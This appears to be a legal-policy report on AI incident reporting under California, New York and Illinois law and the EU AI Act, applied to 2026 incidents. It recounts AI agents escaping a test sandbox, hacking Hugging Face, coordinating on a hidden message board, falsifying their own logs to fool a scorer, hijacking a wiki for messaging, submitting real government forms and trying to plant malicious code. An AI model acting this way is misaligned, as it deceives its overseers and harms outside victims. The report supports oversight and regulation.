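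Article 55(2) requires a provider that has not signed the Code, and does not follow an official European standard, to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. The Commission says the provider should submit several documents, including a report on how it intends to comply. The AI Office has warned that it may send such providers more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work.

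A company that adopted its own reporting policy and omitted cybersecurity breaches would have to explain the omission in its gap analysis, and the AI Office could challenge it before any incident occurred. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Office is likely to judge all developers by the Code's categories.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 contains another duty to report serious incidents, and summaries of the Act sometimes merge the two. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, not to the AI Office.

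A company can owe both reports if it provides both the high-risk system and the model with systemic risk that the system is built on. For example, a developer might sell a recruitment tool built on its own such model, and the tool might systematically reject applicants of one ethnicity.

Article 73 also has an exception for providers of certain high-risk systems that already have an equivalent duty under other EU laws, such as those for energy or banking. Under Article 73, these providers have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The draft guidance gives the example of a power company's system that uses a proxy for household income to decide which areas to cut off. The discrimination is reportable under Article 73, while the infrastructure laws cover the outage. Article 55 has no such exception, so a model's provider must report a serious and irreversible infrastructure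 failure to the AI Office even if the power company has already reported it elsewhere.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026, and several lists in the draft still end in placeholders. The draft does not cover incidents involving models with systemic risk and refers their providers to the Code and the July guidelines. The Commission has also issued a separate reporting template for these providers (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

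The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, according to Cooley. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Articles 3(49), 55(1)(c) or 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

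Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the postponement does not mention it. But the postponement does delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 73 therefore does not yet cover any. This argument looks strong, but it does not apply to providers of models with systemic risk, whose duty under Article 55 does not depend on that classification.

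### How severe the harm must be

The European definition mostly relies on the word "serious", where the American definitions use numbers. The draft guidance is not binding and concerns Article 73, but it is the Commission's fullest account of what "serious" means in this definition.

Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital and a temporary impairment of a bodily function, so a broken leg would normally qualify. It also includes a psychological illness that prevents someone from carrying out significant life activities. A chatbot user's psychotic episode could therefore be reportable if the provider has reason to suspect that the conversations contributed to it.

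Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. If a machine cost €20,000, damage of €900 would not count, but damage of €5,000 would if the machine no longer worked. Under a footnote, the assessment should also generally consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, which could exclude trivial cases but makes the test less predictable.

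Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include losing patient records that nobody can reconstruct and disabling a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ends when engineers restart the grid would not meet this test, although any death it caused could still be reportable.

The draft counts breaches of fundamental-rights obligations only if they significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Act does not describe these breaches as "serious", so a court might find that the draft narrows the text too much.

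### Incidents before a model's release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, so the Act probably does not cover an incident involving an unreleased model. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 60 uses that phrase for planned trials that a national authority has approved. A model escaping from a laboratory test and attacking a real company does not fit that description well.

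The Code suggests that incidents before a model's release also count. Its signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its recitals include development before release in that lifecycle. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Signatories should therefore report such incidents, but it is less clear that the Act would require companies that haven't signed the Code to do so. The question already matters in practice, since OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

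### The invented cases under the EU test

The table below applies the EU test to most of the earlier cases and adds two. In each case, the model is assumed to be on sale in the EU and its provider to have signed the Code.

| Event | US state acts | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no injuries | No | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| The same theft; a buyer uses the model in an attack that injures one person | Yes, if the injury results from the theft | Yes, from the discovery of the theft |
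| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property | No on the strict reading | Yes |
| Human hackers direct the model throughout a $1.1 billion attack | No | Yes, because an indirect link is enough |
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills exactly 50 people | No on the strict reading | Yes; one death would be enough |
| A forklift agent ignores a stop command and breaks one worker's leg | Yes | Yes |
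| The agent obeys every command but misjudges a distance and breaks the leg | Only on a wide view of loss of control | Yes, because a malfunction is enough |
| A chatbot gives a wrong drug dose and the patient needs hospital treatment | Probably not | Yes, if the provider reasonably suspects the link |
| During ordinary work, a model falsifies logs to hide that it switched off a monitor | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |

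In the theft cases, the American duty and the Code differ mainly in timing. The American duty begins only once someone is hurt, whereas the Code requires a report within days of the theft's discovery, when officials could still warn others or help find the thieves. A provider that has not signed the Code and rejects the AI Office's view of breaches might not have to report the first case. Copying the weights leaves the originals intact, so it is hard to call the theft serious harm to property.

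The $900 million attack would clearly be reportable in the EU, and an attack that wiped $5 million worth of one hospital's data probably would be too. It is less clear whether the duty depends on where the victims are. Article 3(49) does not mention location. A provider could argue that Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so an attack on American companies alone is outside the AI Office's remit. However, the same model is on sale in Europe and could do the same there. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where recent incidents had affected the EU. The Commission evidently considers location relevant, but its question does not settle whether the duty depends on it.

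The American test is broader in the log-falsification case because neither Article 3(49) nor Commitment 9 has an equivalent of the state acts' deception category. The Code does treat a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk, so a signatory would have to consider the falsified logs when it next assessed the model. But it would have to send the AI Office an incident report only if the deception led to a listed event.

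The provider's duty to report might then depend on what the monitor was for. The Code's definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models, so a model that disables the system protecting its own weights has arguably caused a serious cybersecurity breach. The argument is much weaker if the monitor only checked the quality of the model's code.

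## Testing the definitions on the incidents of 2026

Real incidents are harder to classify than invented ones because the facts come out gradually, and the company deciding whether to report may have only some of them. The most important case so far is from July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which a model must exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such activity in its public products. It ran the test in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI (2026) said it had never meant to release.

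The models were running as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks in many steps using software tools. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, partly with stolen credentials. They had been instructed to hack within the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its detection system flagged it, and its staff stopped the attack and rebuilt the affected machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it had informed law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out more than 17,000 actions, but it did not know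 whose model the system used.

The next dates come from OpenAI's own investigation, as reported in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of its internal monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI learned of its part about a week after the peak. Its 21 July statement credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity, presumably a reference to the alert two days earlier.

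An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services during the same incident.

OpenAI published its full investigation on 26 August. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an analysis that OpenAI had requested. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

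METR and Redwood's analysis also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had described the agents as looking for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any problem without solving it as intended. The agents spent most of their later effort making those answers look legitimate to the automated scorer, partly by altering the logs of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters legally because falsifying logs looks much more like the deception that one of the four state categories requires than stealing answers does.

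### The three categories that require harm

Only California's act was in force in July 2026, but the result would be the same under the New York and Illinois acts.

The weights category does not fit. The published accounts describe no theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, and the breach injured nobody.

OpenAI lost control of the models even on the narrow view that requires an escape. They left the environment meant to contain them and spent days attacking Hugging Face before anyone at OpenAI realised. But the loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, so it does not apply either. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would probably have covered the incident, because it also included damage to rights in money or property, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Legislators removed property damage from the category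 later that summer. It would have been the simplest reason for OpenAI to report.

The category for harm from a catastrophic risk is harder to apply. The agents' conduct matches two items listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. On the strict reading, these matches don't matter because the damage was far below $1 billion.

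On the looser reading, the danger must have come about, but the damage can stop short of the worst case. A court would probably find that this test was not met, though one could argue otherwise because the California Legislature's findings warned of exactly this kind of event, an AI-run cyberattack on a real company. The attack would still need to have carried a foreseeable and material risk of damage on the statutory scale. The most plausible route to such damage is through Hugging Face's users, since many organisations download models and software from the platform and malicious code planted there could have spread widely. But Hugging Face checked its published software and found it clean, and the agents' known aim was to pass a test.

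### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

The remaining category, deception, does not require a victim. Soon after OpenAI's statement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI applied this category to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the breach might meet any one of the category's conditions, but that it was far less clear that it met all of them.

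They thought it was arguable whether the models had been deceptive. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the models could also be seen as merely using every available means to complete the task, and no public information at that point showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.

The August reports supplied much of the missing evidence. Agents had modified transcripts of their earlier activity, and one lead agent had often assigned this concealment to the others. Falsifying records is hard to describe as just another way of solving the problem.

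After August, the breach probably satisfies this part of the definition. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that a tool for marking tests is not one of its "controls or monitoring". This reply is weak. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, so a check for cheating was a control in the ordinary sense. The altered logs could also have misled any engineer who relied on them.

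The next condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking. Press accounts have tended to read the exclusion too broadly. KQED, for example, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena similarly noted that, as far as they knew, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. So the fact that the breach began in a test should not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

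*The Courtesy Regime*, by the anonymous blogger harmoniousdiscourse, raises a different objection, that OpenAI itself had switched off the relevant controls, so the models had no live safeguard to evade. This is true of the filters that normally block hacking, but the isolated environment and the logs were also controls, and OpenAI had left them on.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability does increase the harm an agent could do, but so do most improvements in AI models. If every such improvement counted, the condition would exclude almost nothing. They also thought that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass harm in the statute.

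The small amount of damage is arguably not decisive, because the condition concerns what the event demonstrated about future risk. Before July, OpenAI relied on its isolated environment to contain the models and on its monitoring to catch them if containment failed. The breach showed that both could fail at once, with hundreds of agents cooperating, and that the agents could get into a well-defended company without human help. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it showed that hacking abilities seen in tests carried over to the real world.

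The definition also requires the model to use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. This is harder to show on OpenAI's July account, in which the dramatic evidence of risk came from the hacking and had little to do with deception. On METR and Redwood's account, the agents hacked Hugging Face mainly to deceive the scorer, so the hacking was part of the deception and the argument for reporting is much stronger.

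Even so, a developer could decide in good faith that the breach fell outside the category, because the breach must meet all three conditions. Suppose a lawyer thought each condition was 70 per cent likely to be met, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Arnold and Llerena argued against this design because an investigator often needs the information a report would produce to tell whether the event was reportable. The breach supports their argument. The best evidence of deception became public more than five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, and only because OpenAI had chosen to give outside researchers its agents' transcripts.

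### What California officials concluded

At a 10 August legislative hearing on privacy and consumer protection, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's committee on the subject, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

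Snow's conclusion is correct for the three categories that require harm. The word "threshold" suits those categories, which depend on an injury, 50 people or $1 billion, but not the deception category, which has no number to reach. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports. Public evidence on deception was then about as limited as when Arnold and Llerena wrote, although OpenAI staff had described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August.

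A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This is right, and it would be a good reason to exclude an ordinary hack by criminals. It does not settle this case, because the company's own models carried out the attack and falsified their records in the process.

On the facts known by the end of August, the officials' answer was therefore defensible but too definite. A developer with the same evidence would have been wise to file, since the report is short and the deception argument was serious. The officials' reading doesn't bind a court, and the act's instruction to construe it liberally favours the view that the incident was reportable. But their reading will influence developers, because a company with a similar incident can cite it as a reason not to report.

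State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued the company over the breach, alleging inadequate safeguards.

### The breach under the EU AI Act

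OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It is less certain that the company was required to do so.

The breach doesn't fit the harms listed in Article 3(49) of the AI Act well. It killed and injured nobody. Hugging Face is an important platform for AI developers, but it is probably not critical infrastructure, and in any case its staff restored the affected systems. The property damage would probably not be serious under the European Commission's draft guidance, because the staff could put the property back into use. A violation of data protection rules might count as a violation of fundamental-rights obligations, but the draft guidance would require it to be large-scale, and the agents reached only a limited set of datasets.

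The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is much clearer. Its list of reportable events includes a serious cybersecurity breach that results from the involvement of the signatory's model. An intrusion that forced Hugging Face to rebuild its machines and replace its credentials fits that description.

The breach also fits the narrower wording in the Commission's guidelines, which cover breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they moved through OpenAI's own research network and gave themselves unauthorized access. If the AI Office is right that Article 55 covers such breaches, the intrusion into OpenAI's network may have been reportable even without the one at Hugging Face.

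Experts disagree more about the timing, because the breach began in an internal test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, argued that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch concluded the opposite. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating, because it is unclear whether an escape counts as real-world testing, which the exemption does not cover.

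Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on the model. It is most plausible for the research prototype, which led the attack and never went on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by late August, but accounts differ on whether it was in early July. harmoniousdiscourse described it as publicly available at the time, while Arnold and Llerena described the systems involved as not yet public. If customers in the EU could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, the exemption would not cover its part in the attack.

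The Code avoids much of this dispute because its signatories agree to report incidents from any stage of a model's life, including development. OpenAI's notification was consistent with that commitment, but it does not prove that the company thought the Act itself required it to notify. The Code also allows signatories to report without admitting wrongdoing.

harmoniousdiscourse argued that no law required anyone to disclose the breach, on the ground that the European rules came into force two weeks afterwards. This confuses the duty to report, which had applied since August 2025, with the Commission's later power to enforce it.

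In another OpenAI incident, that spring, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The public learned of this from a Reuters report. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived.

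OpenAI filed no formal report on another event, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office can therefore discuss an event with a developer without receiving the report the Act describes. By October the office was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

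### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on a live US State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models.

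SB 53 did not require that report. The applications injured nobody and involved no theft of weights, which rules out the weights and loss-of-control categories, and they were far from catastrophic. The deception category does not appear to apply either. The false applications might have misled the State Department, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model hid them from Anthropic or interfered with its monitoring.

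A regulator might still want to know about the episode, because the same boundary between practice and real forms failed in May and again in August. For about three months, the company either did not know of the problem or had not fixed it. The consequences were trivial with visa forms, but they would be more serious if a practice bank transfer turned out to be real.

European law did not require a report either. The model used a public web page much as any visitor would, so the episode is hard to call a cybersecurity breach, and it caused none of the harms in Article 3(49).

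The closest match is in US federal guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published later in October. It defines a "super intelligence control incident", using the Trump administration's term for AI, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm to outsiders or deception.

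Hoefer thought the visa applications looked very much like an incident of this kind, though a company could question whether 20 unfinished forms were "significant". The Hugging Face breach easily meets the definition. But the guidance is voluntary. The White House's AI task force had said earlier in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, but it was still designing a process for this.

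### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A government tester can also be the first to notice an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, began a test on 25 July 2026 with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. According to harmoniousdiscourse, the test produced 19 unsanctioned events. OpenAI disclosed that its models caused two of them and attributed the rest to another laboratory, which it did not name.

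Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the test, acted against a real software project. GovAI listed the episode among the year's incidents as an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

If the model deceived anyone, it deceived the project's maintainers. The deception category in the state acts covers only deception of the developer, Anthropic, which was not running the test. The category would not have applied even if the model had also deceived the institute's staff, because the controls it subverted would have been the institute's, not Anthropic's. The published accounts describe no injury or large loss, so the other three categories don't apply either.

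The institute was in the best position to see what happened, but all four laws place the duty to report incidents on the developer. If an outside tester does not tell the developer about an incident, the developer may have nothing to report. This gap will matter more as governments and outside firms do more of the testing.

Under the EU's Code, the attempt looks like a near miss, which does not need its own report. If the maintainers had accepted the malicious code and users had installed it, the involvement of Anthropic's model would have led to a serious breach of the users' computers. Anthropic, as a signatory, would then have had to report the breach, even though someone else was running the test.

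GovAI observed that the public had learned of the year's incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that AI companies' agents had breached, and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. The state acts column in the table below shows the result under their shared definition, although only California's act was in force.

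| Event | How it became public | US state acts | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI identified its models five days later | California officials said no; arguable under the deception category | Reportable under the Code; disputed under the Act because the breach began in a test. OpenAI notified the authorities |
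| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, spring | Reuters reported it | No | Unclear whether the Act required a report; OpenAI filed one |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Anthropic disclosed it in October | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against a software project in a UK government test, July | OpenAI mentioned the test while describing its own models' conduct | No; the model acted against outsiders, not its developer's controls | Probably not; a near miss |

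## Noticing an incident and keeping the evidence

The reporting duty starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that seldom looks for incidents will rarely have to report one. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a description of their own monitoring methods, rather than prescribing the monitoring they must run. The EU's Code of Practice sets a few specific requirements.

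### What the laws require beforehand

In all three states, a large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, as enacted, also requires the framework to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for detection. A developer might satisfy the wording by writing in its framework that its engineers investigate unusual activity when they notice it. The provision has force mainly because a developer must comply with whatever it publishes. If it promises to monitor every internal agent and monitors only half of them, it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong, so developers have a reason to keep their promises modest. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they must report incidents but have no duty to prepare to detect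 them.

The Code of Practice is more specific. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for serious incidents both inside and outside the company. They must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and provide a clear way for users, companies that build on the model and third parties to report problems. Customers can only use that channel if they recognise an incident. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer, observed in *Thought for the week* that few organisations had updated their response plans to handle AI incidents.

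California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it has no equivalent rule for incident logs. Measure 9.4 of the Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but that documentation only exists once somebody has recognised the incident. GovAI has recommended that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

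The Future of Life Institute also compared what developers had published about incidents through October 2025. It found no serious incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the finding is a baseline for judging the frameworks that large developers must now publish.

### From an alert to a filed report

None of the laws sets out what a company should do internally between the first sign of trouble and the report. In practice, someone has to raise an alert, make an initial assessment, preserve the logs, decide whether the law requires a report, and approve the filing.

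An alert can come from an automated monitor, an employee, a customer or a victim. Monitors raise many false alarms. If a developer's agents carry out 200,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000, reviewers receive 200 false alerts a day, or 6,000 a month, and may have to find one real incident among them. A stricter alert threshold would leave fewer alerts to review but would miss less obvious incidents. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

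When developers fail at this step, it is usually because no alert arrives, so they detect the incident long after it happens. Hoefer described a 2026 case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about the incident in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months.

An engineer often makes the first judgement, seeing a failed job or an odd network request and assuming it is a bug. If that assumption is wrong, the signs are a closed ticket and a later repeat of the incident. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed fit this pattern. Engineers also need questions they can answer. They can usually tell whether a model strayed from its task, hid something or reached an outside system, but not whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

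The next step is to preserve the logs, which can conflict with stopping the harm because shutting down a machine may erase its memory. It is safer to copy logs, as the agent generates them, to a place the agent can't write to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own activity, so a log that an agent can alter is poor evidence. Routine deletion is a more common danger. A company that erased raw logs after 30 days would have lost the record of a tip like the one in Philadelphia weeks before noticing the tip. When logs are lost, the timeline has gaps or relies on the model's own account of what it did.

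Prosecutors may now ask about such gaps. On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told them to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and AI systems did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). In particular, he told them to examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention, under which a model provider does not store prompts and outputs, was reasonable. His memo creates no new obligation and prescribes no record-keeping method, but a developer that can't reconstruct an incident would now have a harder time persuading prosecutors that its compliance programme worked. That August, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had given federal agencies a similar test. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) summed it up as whether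 an organisation can use its logs during an attack.

The lawyers then compare the facts with the legal categories. They need the record itself rather than a summary, because a detail such as whom the model was trying to deceive can determine whether the incident is reportable. The usual failure is to decide on early facts and never reopen the question, leaving a memo that concludes "not reportable" but predates the relevant evidence. Fear of candour also distorts this step. Hoefer noted that a frank report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In a company that worries about this, staff write terse tickets and move the real discussion to phone calls.

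Finally, somebody with authority must approve the filing. A travelling executive or a press office still settling a public statement can hold up a finished draft, leaving a gap between the lawyers' conclusion and the date on the report. Under the Code an initial report can be due in as little as two days, so a committee that meets weekly is too slow. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a named incident commander, a duty roster that runs day and night, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. OpenAI described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Both companies also stressed that they can quickly withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, but they can do so only after somebody notices the fault.

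### The federal readiness practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance that defines a control incident, gives the most detailed official advice on these steps. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a general guide to handling cyberattacks.

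Much of the advice on preparation concerns containment. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should limit communication between agents to intended channels, watch for ways an agent could copy model weights, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Before an incident, a developer should write down its criteria and severity scores, run drills, and open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The agencies also recommend single-use computing infrastructure where possible, but deleting a machine after each task also deletes its local logs, so the company loses that evidence unless it has copied the logs elsewhere.

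According to Hoefer's summary, the agencies recommend that a developer responding to an incident keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and report the lessons. The developer should then strengthen containment before running the agents again.

The agencies' definition of a control incident also affects what evidence a company must keep. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions, which excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. If an agent reads a web page containing hidden commands and obeys them, an attacker has instructed it, and the event is not primarily a control incident. To tell whether an action was instructed, an investigator needs the original instructions and everything the agent read before it acted, as well as a log of its actions.

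In a press release four days after the practices appeared, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. This description is narrower than the joint definition, which also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer deciding what to record should follow the joint definition.

The practices may gain some legal force through SB 53. A large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards and industry best practices, and the developer must comply with its framework. A developer that adopts the federal practices in its framework therefore has to follow them, but one that describes a different approach does not.

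NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work, along with the division of responsibilities between developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. Until someone settles that division, a hospital and the developer of the model in its software may each expect the other to keep the logs.

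### What employees can report

An employee may notice an incident that the monitors miss, or may know that the company has decided not to report one. California law protects employees in both situations, but some more than others.

California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation, so an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has concealed one is protected when telling the state.

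SB 53 adds protection for warnings about dangers that involve no breach of the law, but only for "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, they can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and update its board every quarter.

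The limit matters most for events that fall outside the reporting duty. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, nobody is hurt, and the company doesn't report the theft. This does not violate SB 53, so a network engineer who discovered the theft can't claim to be reporting a violation of that act. Her protection would depend on whether she is a covered employee and whether the theft creates a catastrophic danger.

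It is uncertain whether she is covered. On a broad reading, the definition includes anyone with a role in information security. The whistleblower chapter's wider category for stolen weights particularly supports this reading. On a narrow reading, the definition includes only the safety team, or even only its members who work on catastrophic risk. The institute expects that a court may have to decide.

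Critics argue that the final text protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Institute for Law & AI objected that the law leaves out contractors, whom frontier companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour, and gives outside evaluators no protection from retaliation. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, since it extends to contractors and covers significant harm to even one person.

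The institute also acknowledged an argument for the limit, which is that staff responsible for incidents can best judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That is a good reason for officials to give those reports more weight, but a weak reason to leave other staff unprotected, because officials can discard a poorly informed tip.

The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, because an employee can seek damages and a court order, and the law eases the burden of proof. If only a few dozen people can use the anonymous channel, a company may be able to guess who wrote a complaint, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying to identify them.

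Contractors and other outsiders can report a critical safety incident through the mechanism that Cal OES must run, which is open to any member of the public. But it does not protect contractors from losing their next contract.

### Tracing an action to its source

Agent attribution means tracing an action back to the AI model that took it and the company behind that model. Reporting depends on it because each developer must report incidents involving its own models, and no developer has discovered a reportable incident until someone makes that connection. Victims can seldom make it alone, as Hugging Face found in July.

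Investigators usually trace an intrusion backwards through several companies' records. The victim's logs show the times, the network addresses and the commands that the intruder entered. An address may lead to a rented server, whose owner knows which customer rented it. The customer's account may lead to a model provider, whose logs may show a model producing the same commands at the same moment.

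One missing record can break this chain. Stolen credentials point investigators towards their rightful owner. Under zero data retention, the provider may have no text to compare. If the model's weights are public, the agent may have run on a private computer with no provider. Robinson reported that one question Blanche suggested to prosecutors is whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies.

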